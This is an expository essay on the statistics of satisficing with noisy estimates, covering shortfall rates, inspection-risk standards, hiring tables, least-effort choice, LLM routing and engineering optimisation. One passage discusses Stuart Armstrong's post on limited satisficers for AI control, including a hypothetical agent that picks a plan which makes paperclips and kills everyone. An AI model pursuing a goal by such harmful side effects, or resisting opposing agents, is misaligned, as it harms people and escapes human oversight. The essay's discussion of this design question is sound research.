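| | Exam, pass mark 70 | Exam, pass mark 50 | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an option truly at t passes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an option estimated at t is below t | 77% | 23% | 76% |

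With symmetric noise, the chance in the top row is always one half because it depends only on the errors. The chance in the bottom row also depends on how common each true value is. A home buyer therefore can't infer that her house has an even chance of being good enough just because the surveyor errs equally in both directions. The surveyor's accuracy determines how valuations spread around a house's true value, but she needs to know how true values spread around a valuation.

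As the noise approaches zero, both probabilities approach one half, so confusing them does little harm when measurements are very precise. It does more harm with exam marks or profit forecasts, which are noisier.

Official standards define risk in both ways. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) compares the two definitions for inspectors who judge a batch from a sample. Under ISO 3534-2, the consumer's risk is the chance that a batch with a given unacceptable level of defects passes. Under JCGM 106, it is the chance that a batch is unacceptable, given a passing sample result.

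Göb and colleagues regard the definitions as complementary. The ISO version is useful for designing an inspection. Producers and consumers usually know what level of defects would be serious, so they can choose a test that passes such batches no more than, say, 5% or 10% of the time. An inspector who already has a result needs the JCGM version, because the ISO version depends on the true defect level, which she doesn't know.

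They also argue that the JCGM version is no use for designing an inspection. That may be right for their problem, where the measured value is a count of defective items in a sample and has no business meaning in itself. But a satisficer deciding where to put her cutoff needs the JCGM version, because she wants to know how likely an option that just passes is to be unacceptable. JCGM 106 itself uses this probability to set limits for accepting individual items.

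Jiang and Yang also tested how stable approval decisions are, using 880 dimensions of manufactured parts with 32 measurements of each. For every dimension, they drew 5,000 new samples from the existing measurements and checked how often the score reached 1.33. For at least half of the dimensions, the decision was the same every time or almost every time. But for about 8% of them, the less common decision came up in more than 20% of the samples.

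These figures measure how easily a decision could have changed, but not how often it was wrong. The new samples produce scores centred roughly on the original estimate, so a dimension that scored exactly 1.33 would pass about half the time, even if good processes were rare. To find the chance that its true score is below 1.33, an engineer would also need to know how true scores are distributed across comparable dimensions.

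## What share of all accepted options is unacceptable

A buyer who takes the first house that passes may well get one whose estimated value is some way above her minimum. So her overall risk is the *accepted shortfall rate*, the share of all accepted options that are truly below the threshold. In the running example, this rate is 55%, compared with 76% for options estimated exactly at the threshold.

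A first-acceptable satisficer examines options in random order, so her choice is a random draw from all the options that would pass. In the running example 24% of options pass, so she stops after about four on average. If she already knows how good houses in the area usually are, a house that passes after twenty rejections is as likely to be good as one that passes immediately. If she doesn't know, twenty rejections are evidence that good houses are rare there, and she should trust a passing valuation less.

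### Averaging over the estimates that pass

In the normal case, the regression formula and the spread of true values around it give the chance that an option estimated at x falls short:

Φ((t − m − r(x − m)) / (s√(1 − r)))

This chance equals the at-threshold shortfall rate when x equals t, and it falls steadily as x rises. The accepted shortfall rate is the average of this chance over all estimates from t upward, weighted by how common each estimate is. The table splits the accepted options in the running example into four bands.

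| Estimate | Share of accepted options | Share of the band that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 40% | 70% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 27% | 57% |
| 2 to 3 | 26% | 39% |
| Above 3 | 7% | 16% |
| All accepted options | 100% | 55% |

An option estimated at 2 is worth 1 on average, so it has an even chance of being acceptable. About two-thirds of accepted options have estimates below 2.

The share of accepted options that are unacceptable is an average of the chances that each one falls short. That chance is highest for options estimated to be exactly at the threshold, so the overall share must be lower than the rate there. With normal distributions, this is true wherever the threshold lies. But when passing estimates cluster just above the threshold, the average mostly reflects the riskiest options.

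### A threshold equal to the average option

If the threshold is exactly the average true value, so that k = 0, the rate has a simple formula:

1/2 − arcsin(√r)/π

We can prove this geometrically by plotting each option as a point. Its horizontal position is its true value, measured from the mean in units of s, and its vertical position is its error, in units of e. True values and errors are normal and independent, so the points are spread equally in every direction around the centre. The share of options in any wedge with its tip at the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

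1. Unacceptable options lie to the left of the vertical axis.
2. An option passes when its true value and error add up to at least the average. The passing options lie on one side of a straight line through the centre, so they fill 180°.
3. With perfect estimates this line would be the vertical axis. Noise tilts it away from the axis by the angle whose tangent is e/s.
4. The unacceptable options that pass fill the wedge between the line and the axis.

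The accepted shortfall rate is the angle of the tilt divided by 180°. The cosine of this angle is √r, which gives the formula above. When e equals s, the tilt is 45° and a quarter of accepted options fall short. When e is half of s, the tilt is about 27° and the rate is 15%.

*The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) includes tables for this calculation in hiring. They give the share of satisfactory employees among those an employer selects with a test, for eleven base rates and eleven selection rates. The test's validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance, which corresponds to √r here. If half of all applicants are satisfactory and the employer takes the top half on a test with a validity of 0.70, 75% of those selected are satisfactory. This matches the result for r = 0.5, since √0.5 is about 0.71.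 *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* equates this percentage with the positive predictive value in diagnostic testing. The accepted shortfall rate is the remainder, here 25%.

### Higher and lower thresholds

For other thresholds the line does not pass through the centre, so the results have to be calculated numerically. The next table compares them with the at-threshold rates from the previous section.

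| Threshold height, k | Accepted shortfall rate, r = 0.8 | Accepted shortfall rate, r = 0.5 | At-threshold rate, r = 0.8 | At-threshold rate, r = 0.5 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 82% | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 67% | 76% | 84% |
| 0 | 15% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 4% | 7% | 33% | 24% | 16% |

The share of accepted options that fall short rises steeply with the threshold. With a reliability of 0.5, it is 7% when the threshold is one standard deviation below the average option and 55% when it is one standard deviation above. When the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, most accepted options fall short even with a reliability of 0.8. In the exam with a pass mark of 70, about 53% of the students who pass have a true mark below 70.

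Every figure for accepted options is below the base rate, so the estimates always help. Taylor and Russell published their tables to make this point. If half of all applicants are satisfactory and an employer hires the top 30% on a test with a validity of 0.50, 74% of those hired are satisfactory. By the usual measure of the time, the same test was only 13% efficient, which had made people pessimistic about testing.

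The same tables show that when good applicants are rare, most of the people hired can be unsatisfactory. If only 5% of applicants are satisfactory and the employer hires the top 5% on the same test, 76% of those hired are unsatisfactory. Random hiring would produce only about a fifth as many satisfactory employees.

A chooser can sometimes detect the problem from the pass rate alone. Göb and colleagues give an equation that links the two kinds of mistake. In the terms used here, it is

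unacceptable options accepted = options accepted − acceptable options + acceptable options rejected

In the running example, 24.0% of all options pass, 15.9% are acceptable, and 5.1% are acceptable but rejected, so 24.0 − 15.9 + 5.1 = 13.2% pass but are unacceptable. The number of acceptable options rejected can't be negative, so if more options pass than are acceptable, the number of unacceptable options that pass is at least the difference. If a city believes that one building contractor in ten is competent but its assessment passes one in five, it should expect at least half of those who pass to be incompetent, however the assessment works.

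### Specific and global consumer's risk

Inspectors in factories face the same calculation. JCGM (2012), the joint committee whose guide to checking products came up in the previous section, defines two risks for the consumer:

- The *specific consumer's risk* is the chance that a particular accepted item, whose measured value the inspector knows, is outside the specification.
- The *global consumer's risk* is the chance that an item picked at random from production is outside the specification and passes inspection anyway.

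For an item measured exactly at a single limit, the specific risk is the at-threshold shortfall rate. The global risk is the sum of the specific risks of all passing measurements, each weighted by how often that measurement occurs.

The global risk is a share of all items, including those that fail inspection. A customer receives only the items that pass, so she needs to divide it by the acceptance rate:

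accepted shortfall rate = global consumer's risk / acceptance rate

In the running example, the global risk is 13.2%, meaning that 13.2% of all options are unacceptable but pass anyway. Since 24.0% of all options pass, 55% of those that pass are unacceptable (13.2 divided by 24.0). NASA's handbook on measurement decisions calls the first figure the unconditional false accept risk and the second the conditional false accept risk.

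The difference is small when most items pass, as in JCGM's resistor example, where about 90% of production meets the specification. The inspectors accept a resistor only if its measured value is at least 0.02 ohms inside both specified limits. The results for an average batch of 100 resistors are as follows.

| | Within specification | Outside specification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83 | 1 | 84 |
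| Rejected | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The global consumer's risk is 1 in 100 and the accepted shortfall rate is 1 in 84, so both round to 1%. Inspection reduces the share of bad resistors reaching customers from 10% to about 1%, but seven of the 16 rejected resistors were good.

If the inspectors used the specification limits as cutoffs, as a naive satisficer would, they would accept about 89% of resistors. By a calculation from JCGM's figures, about 2% of the accepted resistors would be outside the specification, compared with 30% of resistors measured exactly at the upper limit. The overall rate is much lower because few resistors measure close to the limits.

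Dividing by the wrong group is an easy mistake. In its ball-bearing example, JCGM calculates a global producer's risk of about 7.5%, which is the share of all bearings that are good but fail inspection. The guide then describes this as about 75 good bearings in every 1,000 that fail. But JCGM's figures imply that about 11.6% of all bearings fail, including the 7.5% that are good and 4.1% that are bad. So about 65% of the failing bearings are good, or 650 in every 1,000.

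NASA adds that the base rate often affects these risks more than anything else. It criticises the common rule that an item's tolerance should be at least four times the measurement uncertainty, because the rule limits noise but doesn't account for the share of items that were good before the test. If every instrument of a model is within its limits beforehand, none of the accepted ones can be bad, however crude the test is.

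### More noise with the same threshold

Suppose the surveyor becomes less careful and all her errors double. She now overvalues by $1,000 a house that she would have overvalued by $500, and her undervaluations double too. The buyer keeps the same threshold and the same cutoff. The effect depends on whether a house is acceptable:

- An unacceptable house passes only if its error is positive. Doubling the error raises its valuation further, so it still passes. Some unacceptable houses that used to fail may now pass as well.
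- An acceptable house fails only if its error is negative. Doubling the error lowers its valuation further, so it still fails. Some acceptable houses that used to pass may now fail as well.

Scaling up the errors can therefore cause unacceptable houses to be accepted and acceptable ones to be rejected, but never the reverse, so the accepted shortfall rate can't fall. The proof works for any increase in scale and any distribution, even when errors depend on true value. The next table shows the effect on 1,000 options in the running example, of which 159 are acceptable.

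| Noise, e | Acceptable options accepted | Unacceptable options accepted | Accepted shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 124 | 61 | 33% |
| 1 | 108 | 132 | 55% |
| 2 | 95 | 232 | 71% |
| Extremely large | 79 | 421 | 84% |

If estimates are perfect, none of the accepted options are unacceptable. Among options estimated to be exactly at the threshold, the unacceptable share approaches one half as the noise in the estimates vanishes. When the noise is extremely large, half of all options pass regardless of quality, so the unacceptable share of accepted options equals the unacceptable share of all options.

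More noise raises the accepted shortfall rate even when the threshold is below the average option, as it is for the mostly clean restaurants. In that case, more noise lowers the at-threshold rate.

The proof assumes that the same errors become larger. A new, independent source of error could cancel some of the old ones and push a bad house's estimate back below the cutoff. The conclusion still holds if the errors are normal, because two independent normal errors sum to a normal error with a larger standard deviation.

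### More noise with a fixed number of places

Some choosers have a fixed number of places to fill, so they move the cutoff until that many options pass. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) compares this case with a fixed threshold. It proves that when the selection rate is fixed, reducing noise never lowers the share of selected options that meet a standard of quality, whatever the standard.

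Reducing the noise lowers the chance of selection for options below a certain true value and raises it for those above. The total number selected stays the same, so better options take the places of worse ones. This holds for any distribution, provided the errors change only in scale. Lu and Smits note that in earlier examples of helpful noise, the economists Lagziel and Lehrer added an independent error that changed the shape of the error distribution.

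Suppose a college admits 240 of every 1,000 applicants, whose scores follow the running example. Of those admitted, 55% fall short when e is 1 and 42% when e is 0.5. Even with perfect scores, 34% fall short, because only 159 applicants are good enough for the 240 places. A satisficer with perfect scores would leave the other 81 places empty.

### Why the average can improve while decisions get worse

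Lu and Smits found that, with a fixed threshold, more noise can raise the average true value of the selected options even though the losses from wrong decisions grow. They measure the loss from each wrong decision by the distance between the option's true value and the threshold, so a mistake about an option close to the threshold causes only a small loss.

Suppose the true marks in the exam class still average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, but the pass mark is lowered to 44. The table shows what happens as luck on the day has a larger effect on exam results. The last column gives the loss from wrong passes and wrong fails, averaged over the whole class.

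| Noise, in marks | Share who pass | Average true mark of those who pass | Accepted shortfall rate | Average loss, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 60.4 | 0% | 0 |
| 8 | 92% | 60.9 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 81% | 61.2 | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| 40 | 65% | 60.9 | 1.6% | 5.0 |

When the noise is 8 marks, a student with a true mark of 46 has a 40% chance of failing, while one with a true mark of 60 has a 2% chance. The students who fail because of noise are therefore mostly weaker than the average student who passes, so losing them raises the average true mark of those who pass. Some students with true marks below 44 pass by luck and lower that average, but only about 2% of the class is that weak.

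Lu and Smits express this in terms of two quantities, the selected options' total margin above the threshold and the number of options selected. The average margin is the total divided by the number selected. More noise never increases the total, but if the number selected falls by a larger percentage than the total does, the average rises.

If true values and errors are normal and independent, more noise can raise the average true value of accepted options only when more than about 79.95% of options would pass without noise (k below about −0.84). The average then rises until the noise has brought the pass rate down to 79.95%, and falls after that. If the threshold is at or above the value of the average option, more noise always lowers the average. If the errors are instead positively correlated with true value, so that they tend to be higher for better options, some increase in noise raises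 the average whenever more than half of the options would pass without noise.

The average is therefore a poor way to judge a satisficer with a low threshold. It rises when she rejects options that are good enough but unexciting, although a satisficer is meant to accept them. An examiner who looked only at the average true mark of passing students would prefer the exam with 16 marks of noise to a perfect one, even though the noisy exam fails many students who should pass and passes some who shouldn't.

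Someone who wants the best possible option might reasonably be pleased with the higher average, but that would be a reason to raise the cutoff. If marking were perfectly accurate and the cutoff passed the same 81% of the class, the average true mark of those who passed would be 62.6.

Lu and Smits apply the result to people who decide whether to have a treatment. Suppose two groups would benefit equally from it and face the same cost, but one group judges its benefit less accurately. If nearly everyone would gain from the treatment, those who choose it in the less accurate group can have a higher average benefit than those who choose it in the other group. The less accurate group as a whole still does worse, because many members who would gain from the treatment decline it. A researcher who saw results only for the people treated could conclude that the treatment suits that group better.

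## Why choosing the least effort raises the unacceptable share

The accepted shortfall rate of 55% in the running example applies when the chooser examines options in random order. A *least-effort satisficer* instead takes the option that requires the least money, time or trouble among those whose estimates reach the cutoff. She can find it by examining options in order of increasing effort and stopping at the first that passes. With 20 options from the running example, her choice could be unacceptable anywhere from 10% to 94% of the time, depending on how effort is related to value.

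### Armstrong's minimum of effort

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, a 2015 post about controlling artificial intelligence, Stuart Armstrong describes the intuitive satisficer as an agent that "does the minimum of effort to reach its goal" and disturbs the outside world no more than it has to. He argues that the usual definition of a satisficer doesn't guarantee this behaviour. A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A designer who wants the agent to keep its effort low must define effort and build in a preference for less of it.

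One commenter on the post imagined an agent that wants to make ten paperclips. If a plan that makes them and a plan that makes them and also kills everyone take similar effort, the agent may simply take whichever it finds first. Another commenter suggested that the agent should consider options in ascending order of effort and harmful side effects. An agent that keeps a room properly lit would then consider adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. The commenter wrote this rule as

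minimise n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀

Here u(x) is the desirability of option x, u₀ is the threshold, and n(x) measures effort and side effects. If the agent has only a noisy estimate of u(x), this is the least-effort satisficer's rule.

Armstrong wanted a milder agent, whose threshold would depend on how easy the goal was to achieve. Among other things, it shouldn't have large effects on the world for small gains, or put up effective resistance to an agent with the opposite goal. He worried that an agent might reach its threshold in a harmful way. But when estimates are noisy, an agent that uses harmless methods can still fail to reach the threshold.

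*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes another way for an agent to choose an option. The agent mixes a freely chosen action with a counteracting one to keep its expected result within a target range, so it has no built-in preference for the acceptable action that takes the least effort.

### Three relations between effort and value

Suppose a buyer chooses from 20 houses, with true values and noise as in the running example. Her threshold and cutoff are both 1. On average, 4.8 of the 20 houses pass. No houses pass in about one in 240 such groups, and the rates below exclude those groups.

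Effort might be unrelated to value if only the paperwork makes some houses take more effort than others. The passing house that takes the least effort is then a random draw from the houses that pass, so her choice is unacceptable 55% of the time, however many houses there are.

If effort, here the price, rises with the estimate, the cheapest passing house is the one with the lowest passing estimate. Prices could follow the estimates if sellers see the surveyor's valuations. A house estimated at exactly 1 falls short 76% of the time, and houses with higher estimates fall short less often, so the buyer's risk depends on how close the lowest passing estimate is to the cutoff.

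1. The lowest passing estimate is x when one house has that estimate and none of the other 19 has an estimate between 1 and x.
2. Let G(x) be the share of all houses with estimates between 1 and x. The chance that none of the other 19 is in this range is (1 − G(x))¹⁹.
3. Any of the 20 houses could be the one estimated at x, so the density of the lowest passing estimate is 20f(x)(1 − G(x))¹⁹, where f is the density of the estimates.
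4. Averaging the chance of a shortfall at each x with these weights gives 70%.

The lowest passing estimate averages 1.25 and the house's true value averages 0.62.

If effort rises with true value, the cheapest passing house is the one with the lowest true value. This could happen if sellers know their houses better than the surveyor does and charge what the houses are worth. Any unacceptable house is then cheaper than any acceptable one, so she takes an unacceptable house whenever at least one passes. In the running example, 13.2% of all houses are unacceptable but pass. The chance that a group of 20 contains no such house is (1 − 0.132)²⁰, or about 6%, so her choice is unacceptable about 94% of the time.

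The table shows how these rates change with the number of options.

| Number of options | Effort unrelated to value | Effort rises with the estimate | Effort rises with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| 20 | 55% | 70% | 94% |
| 100 | 55% | 75% | Over 99.9% |

When effort rises with the estimate, the passing house that takes the least effort is the one with the lowest passing estimate. That estimate tends to be closer to the threshold when there are more houses to choose from. With 100 houses, it averages 1.05. The unacceptable share can't exceed 76%, because a house estimated exactly at the threshold has a 76% chance of being unacceptable.

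When effort rises with true value, the unacceptable share has no such ceiling. Each additional house is another chance for a bad one to be overvalued enough to pass, and a single bad house that passes is chosen over every good one because it takes less effort. The unacceptable share therefore approaches 100% as the number of houses grows.

A low threshold gives only partial protection. In the city where 84% of restaurants are clean enough, if ratings are as noisy as in the running example, a visitor who picks a passing restaurant at random has a 7% chance of getting an unacceptable one. If she picks the cheapest of 20 passing restaurants, her risk is about 20% when prices follow the ratings and 65% when prices follow true cleanliness.

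Prices usually follow true quality only loosely, so the 94% for houses is an extreme case. But even a loosely related price contains information the estimate lacks. If a house has a good valuation and a surprisingly low price, the surveyor may have missed something, and the buyer can use the price to correct the valuation. A least-effort satisficer instead treats the low price purely as a saving.

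Choosing the least effort can also help the chooser. If electricians charge by the hour and better ones finish faster, effort falls as true value rises, so the cheapest electrician who passes is also the best one who passes. With 20 electricians from the running example, this choice is unacceptable only if no acceptable electrician passes, which happens about 10% of the time.

### Comparison with a maximiser

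A maximiser with the same 20 options picks the option with the highest estimate and ignores effort. Despite the optimizer's curse, she is much less likely than most of the satisficers to end up with an unacceptable option.

| Option chosen from 20 | Average estimate | Average true value | Average overestimation | Share unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing option | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 55% |
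| Lowest passing estimate | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Lowest true value that passes | 1.56 | 0.08 | 1.48 | 94% |
| Highest estimate | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 34% |

The option with the highest estimate has the largest expected error in the group, but its true value is still above the threshold on average. The true value of the option with the lowest passing estimate is well below the threshold on average, even though its expected error is smaller.

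This is a tradeoff between the accuracy of the estimate and the quality of the option. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting her forecasts might prefer a project that barely clears the threshold, because its forecast is likely to be closer to the truth, though her company would usually do better with the project that has the highest forecast.

Choosing the passing option with the lowest true value is worse on both counts. It falls short 94% of the time, and its average overestimation is even larger than the maximiser's. An option worth 0.08 needs an error of at least 0.92 to pass.

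More options help the maximiser, because the highest estimate tends to rise and half of that increase reflects a real improvement. Her choice is unacceptable 50% of the time with 5 options, 34% with 20 and 16% with 100. These rates leave out groups in which nothing passes. Over the same range, the chance that the option with the lowest passing estimate is unacceptable rises from 60% to 75%.

The comparison depends on the errors being random and thin-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. A very high estimate then usually reflects both a good option and a favorable error. If huge errors were more common than huge true values, the highest estimate could be almost entirely error, and an option with a moderate estimate might be safer. The same could happen if sellers could inflate their own valuations.

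The table also omits how much effort the maximiser's choice takes. If effort rises with value, the option with the highest estimate may take the most effort of the 20, and the satisficer may have set a threshold to avoid that effort.

### Whether a sensible satisficer would do this

People may seem unlikely to choose the lowest passing estimate deliberately. If two houses pass at the same price, for example, a sensible buyer takes the one with the higher valuation. Moral philosophers have raised a similar objection to satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough.

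*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater 2023) describes an example by Tim Mulgan in which a runaway trolley is carrying ten people toward a cliff. A bystander could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man, Bob, so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob still saves the ten passengers, so a satisficer might count the outcome as good enough, even though pushing the sandbag would save Bob too. Ben Bradley named this problem the "gratuitous prevention of goodness".

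Richard Yetter Chappell's version of satisficing avoids this by limiting the effort that morality can require. Chappell (2017) measures effort by the willpower an act takes, not by how much welfare the agent loses. An agent who does more than the required minimum must do as much good as she can at that level of effort. If shooting Bob and pushing the sandbag take equal willpower, she must push the sandbag.

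Slater replies that this works only if the two options take equal effort. If shooting Bob takes slightly less effort than pushing the sandbag, and morality requires no effort in this situation, Chappell's rule again permits the shooting. In Slater's general version of such cases, one option takes five units of effort and produces 10 units of good, while another takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000.

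The house buyer's defence has the same weakness. She can promise to take the better of two equally priced houses, but the houses that pass will seldom cost exactly the same. If a slightly cheaper house is also slightly worse, her preference for low prices leads her to choose a house closer to the threshold, even though she doesn't want one that barely passes.

Some organisations adopt such a rule openly. LexBlog, a legal news site, describes a US government purchasing method called "lowest price technically acceptable", in which officials award the contract to the cheapest proposal they judge acceptable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the main defence agencies used this method for 25% (plus or minus 10 percentage points) of contracts worth at least $5 million in the 2018 fiscal year.

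GAO lists eight criteria that a purchase must meet before the Department of Defense may use the method. One is that officials can evaluate the proposals with little or no subjectivity. This reduces the risk that the cheapest proposal passes because of an error of judgement. Another is that officials are highly confident that reviewing the more expensive proposals wouldn't reveal other benefits. This restricts the method to purchases where quality above the threshold has little value.

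Companies also use least-effort rules to choose between language models. Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *IPR*, describe a system at Amazon that predicts how well each model would answer a user's prompt. It discards models whose predicted quality is too low and sends the prompt to the cheapest one left. If two models cost the same, it picks the one with the higher predicted quality. But prices differ by up to 12 times, so this tie-break can't do much to keep choices away from the threshold.

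More capable models usually cost more, so effort rises with both estimated and true quality. Feng and colleagues report that their system cut costs by 43.9% while matching the quality of the strongest model in one family. But a system can match that model's overall quality and still fall short on individual prompts, because very good answers can offset bad ones.

Systems of this kind don't always choose the cheapest acceptable model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines why they may favour an expensive model when a cheaper one would do equally well. It judges acceptability by the models' observed results, which a system doesn't have when it chooses. Some of the apparent waste could therefore protect against shortfalls, but a consistent bias toward expensive models would also waste money on prompts where the cheaper model was clearly adequate.

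A task with several steps can have a very large number of options when each step can use a different model. *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used noisy tests to search millions of combinations for the cheapest one that met a quality threshold. It says that earlier methods based on rules of thumb often fail to meet the threshold strictly.

People may prefer an option that barely passes for reasons other than saving effort. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, discuss document searches that return every document in which a model's confidence exceeds a chosen level. Lowering this level finds more of the relevant documents but usually lets in more irrelevant ones too. A user who wants 90% of the results to be relevant therefore has a reason to choose the lowest level that seems to achieve this in a sample. Zeighami and colleagues report that some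 earlier methods frequently achieved less than 65% when the target was 90%. They attribute this to poor estimates of quality, which do the most damage when the user prefers settings close to the limit.

### Landing on the limit without meaning to

Engineers can also reach the threshold while trying to make a design as good as possible. In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) designed a pair of telecommunication satellites and tried to maximise the working life of one of them. The design had to meet several constraints, including limits on how long the satellite takes to climb to its final orbit and how much propellant it uses.

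They first searched for the best design without allowing for uncertainty. The software found one with a working life of 20.43 years, exactly at both of these limits. When they then allowed for uncertainty in quantities such as thruster performance, the design broke one limit 50.45% of the time and the other 50.30% of the time. It almost never broke the limits on total launch mass or on the second satellite, where it had room to spare.

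These two rates are close to one half because the study centred its uncertainties on the predicted values, which makes the predictions like calibrated estimates exactly at a threshold. The design as a whole is riskier because it must meet both limits. The study's sensitivity analysis indicates that mostly different sources of uncertainty affect whether the design meets each limit. If we treat the two outcomes as independent, the design would break at least one limit about 75% of the time.

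The search used the satellite's full allowance of time and propellant because any unused part could extend its working life. The resulting design barely met its requirements, though nobody had asked for that. A cost-cutting search also uses up the available margin when each saving brings a design closer to a limit.

The problem is worse when the search relies on a model that is wrong about some designs. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that designs that are optimal according to a learned model frequently violate the real requirements.

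Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often this happens in three engineering problems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. In each, a fast model estimated whether a design met a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction. An optimiser then searched for the cheapest design that passed, and a slower simulation checked whether it actually met the requirement. About 49% of the chosen reactor designs, 37% of the plant designs and 51% of the water networks failed this check.

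Adding a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error for about 90% of random designs barely helped. The failure rates became 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. In further tests on the reactor and the plant, the margin still covered the error for at least about 90% of random designs, but in the worst run it covered only 17% of the designs the optimiser chose.

Being close to the limit explains only part of this. Thind and colleagues also tested random designs that were equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimiser's chosen designs less often than the random ones, by between 12 and 70 percentage points. We would expect this gap if reducing effort tends to reduce true quality, because among designs with the same estimated quality, the one requiring the least effort would then tend to be the one whose quality the model overestimates most.

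To check that the search for savings was the cause, they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser toward a fixed safe design. As they strengthened the penalty, the margin covered more of the chosen designs, and in 28 of 30 runs it eventually covered them all.

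## When the distribution of options or errors is not normal

Most of the figures so far assume that true values and errors are both normally distributed. Book sales and incomes aren't, and surveyors occasionally make mistakes far larger than a normal curve would predict. If the true values follow a different distribution, options that barely pass can be more or less suspect than the normal formula implies. A very high estimate can also be as untrustworthy as one that barely passes when the errors aren't normal.

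### The slope at the threshold

Let f be the density of true values, so f(v) measures how common options worth about v are. An option estimated at exactly t with an error of u has a true value of t − u, so it falls short when u is positive. If the errors are small and normally distributed, a short calculation gives the fraction of options estimated at t that fall short, for any smooth f.

1. Over the narrow range that the errors cover, the density is close to a straight line: f(t − u) ≈ f(t) − u·f′(t), where f′(t) is its slope at t.
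2. To find the options that fall short, weight this line by the probability of each error and add up over the positive errors. Half of all errors are positive, so the first term contributes f(t)/2. The second contributes −f′(t)·e/√(2π), because e/√(2π) is the average error when negative errors count as zero.
3. Over all errors, positive and negative, the second term cancels and the total is f(t).
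4. Dividing the result of step 2 by this total gives the rate:

1/2 − (f′(t)/f(t))·e/√(2π)

The ratio f′(t)/f(t) is the proportional change in the density for each unit of value, and e/√(2π) is about 0.4e. If houses become 2% rarer with each extra $100 of value, the ratio is −0.0002 per dollar. If the surveyor's errors have a standard deviation of $500, a house estimated to be worth exactly the threshold has about a 54% chance of falling short.

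The average option doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose house values are spread evenly between $5,000 and $20,000, so the density is flat and the average is $12,500. With the same surveyor, a house valued at exactly the threshold falls short half the time, whether the threshold is $12,500, $15,000 or $18,000. Distance from the mean matters for normally distributed options only because the proportional slope of a normal curve, −(t − m)/s², gets steeper further from the mean.

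The approximation gets worse as noise grows. In the running example it gives 54% when e is 0.1, which is correct to the nearest percentage point. It gives 70% instead of 67% when e is 0.5, and 90% instead of 76% when e is 1.

### Exponential and power-law options

An exponential density falls by the same percentage with every extra unit of value, so its proportional slope is constant. If the smallest possible value is 0 and the average is b, that slope is −1/b. The at-threshold rate is then almost exactly Φ(e/b) for any threshold at least several standard deviations of noise above zero.

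With b = 1 and e = 0.5, the rate is 69% at thresholds of both 3 and 5, although 95% of all options fall below 3 and 99.3% fall below 5. For normal options with the same standard deviation and noise, and thresholds equally far above their mean, the rates would be 81% and 96%. The accepted shortfall rate is also constant for exponential options, at 25%, because estimates above a high threshold exceed it by 1 on average, however high it is.

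Under a power law, the proportional slope flattens as values rise, so the effect weakens. Book sales are a common example, with a few titles selling far more than the rest. Suppose the smallest value is 1 and the share of options worth more than v is 1/v², so that one in 100 is worth more than 10 and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The proportional slope, f′(t)/f(t), is then −3/t. The table gives the results for noise of 1.

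| Threshold | Base rate | At-threshold shortfall rate | Accepted shortfall rate | Average accepted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 62% | 10% | 20 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 56% | 4% | 40 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 51% | 0.8% | 200 |

The average accepted estimate is about twice the threshold, so most accepted options clear it comfortably. A publisher with a very high standard would be right to trust most of the manuscripts that pass, even though almost no manuscripts meet that standard.

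This depends on the errors staying the same size, but a forecaster who is off by 1 on a book worth 10 will probably be off by more than 1 on a book worth 100. If errors are proportional to true value, it's easier to work with logarithms. The logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential distribution, so the at-threshold rate no longer depends on the threshold. With typical errors of about 20%, the rate is roughly 66% at any high threshold.

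### A density that rises at the threshold

If options become more common as values rise past t, most options that barely pass are acceptable. This can happen even when the threshold is well above the average option.

Suppose three-quarters of the builders in a city are amateurs, whose true quality averages 0, and the rest are trained, with an average of 5. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The city requires a quality of 3.5, and the errors in its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Average quality across all builders is 1.25, and 77% of them are below the standard. But only 29% of those rated exactly 3.5 fall short, because amateurs of nearly that quality are very rare, while trained builders become more common as quality rises from 3 to 4. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation would give a rate of 58%.

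Gary Smith, who writes a newsletter on statistics, explains regression toward the mean using a student who scores 90 on a test with an average of 50. He argues that the student's ability is more likely to be below 90 than above it because far more people have abilities below 90. This conclusion is right if abilities follow a bell curve, but the same argument would give the wrong answer for the builders. Unless the noise is large, the answer depends on how many people have abilities a little below 90 and how many have abilities a little above. The thousands with abilities near 50 barely affect it because hardly any of them could score 90.

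### Two separate groups

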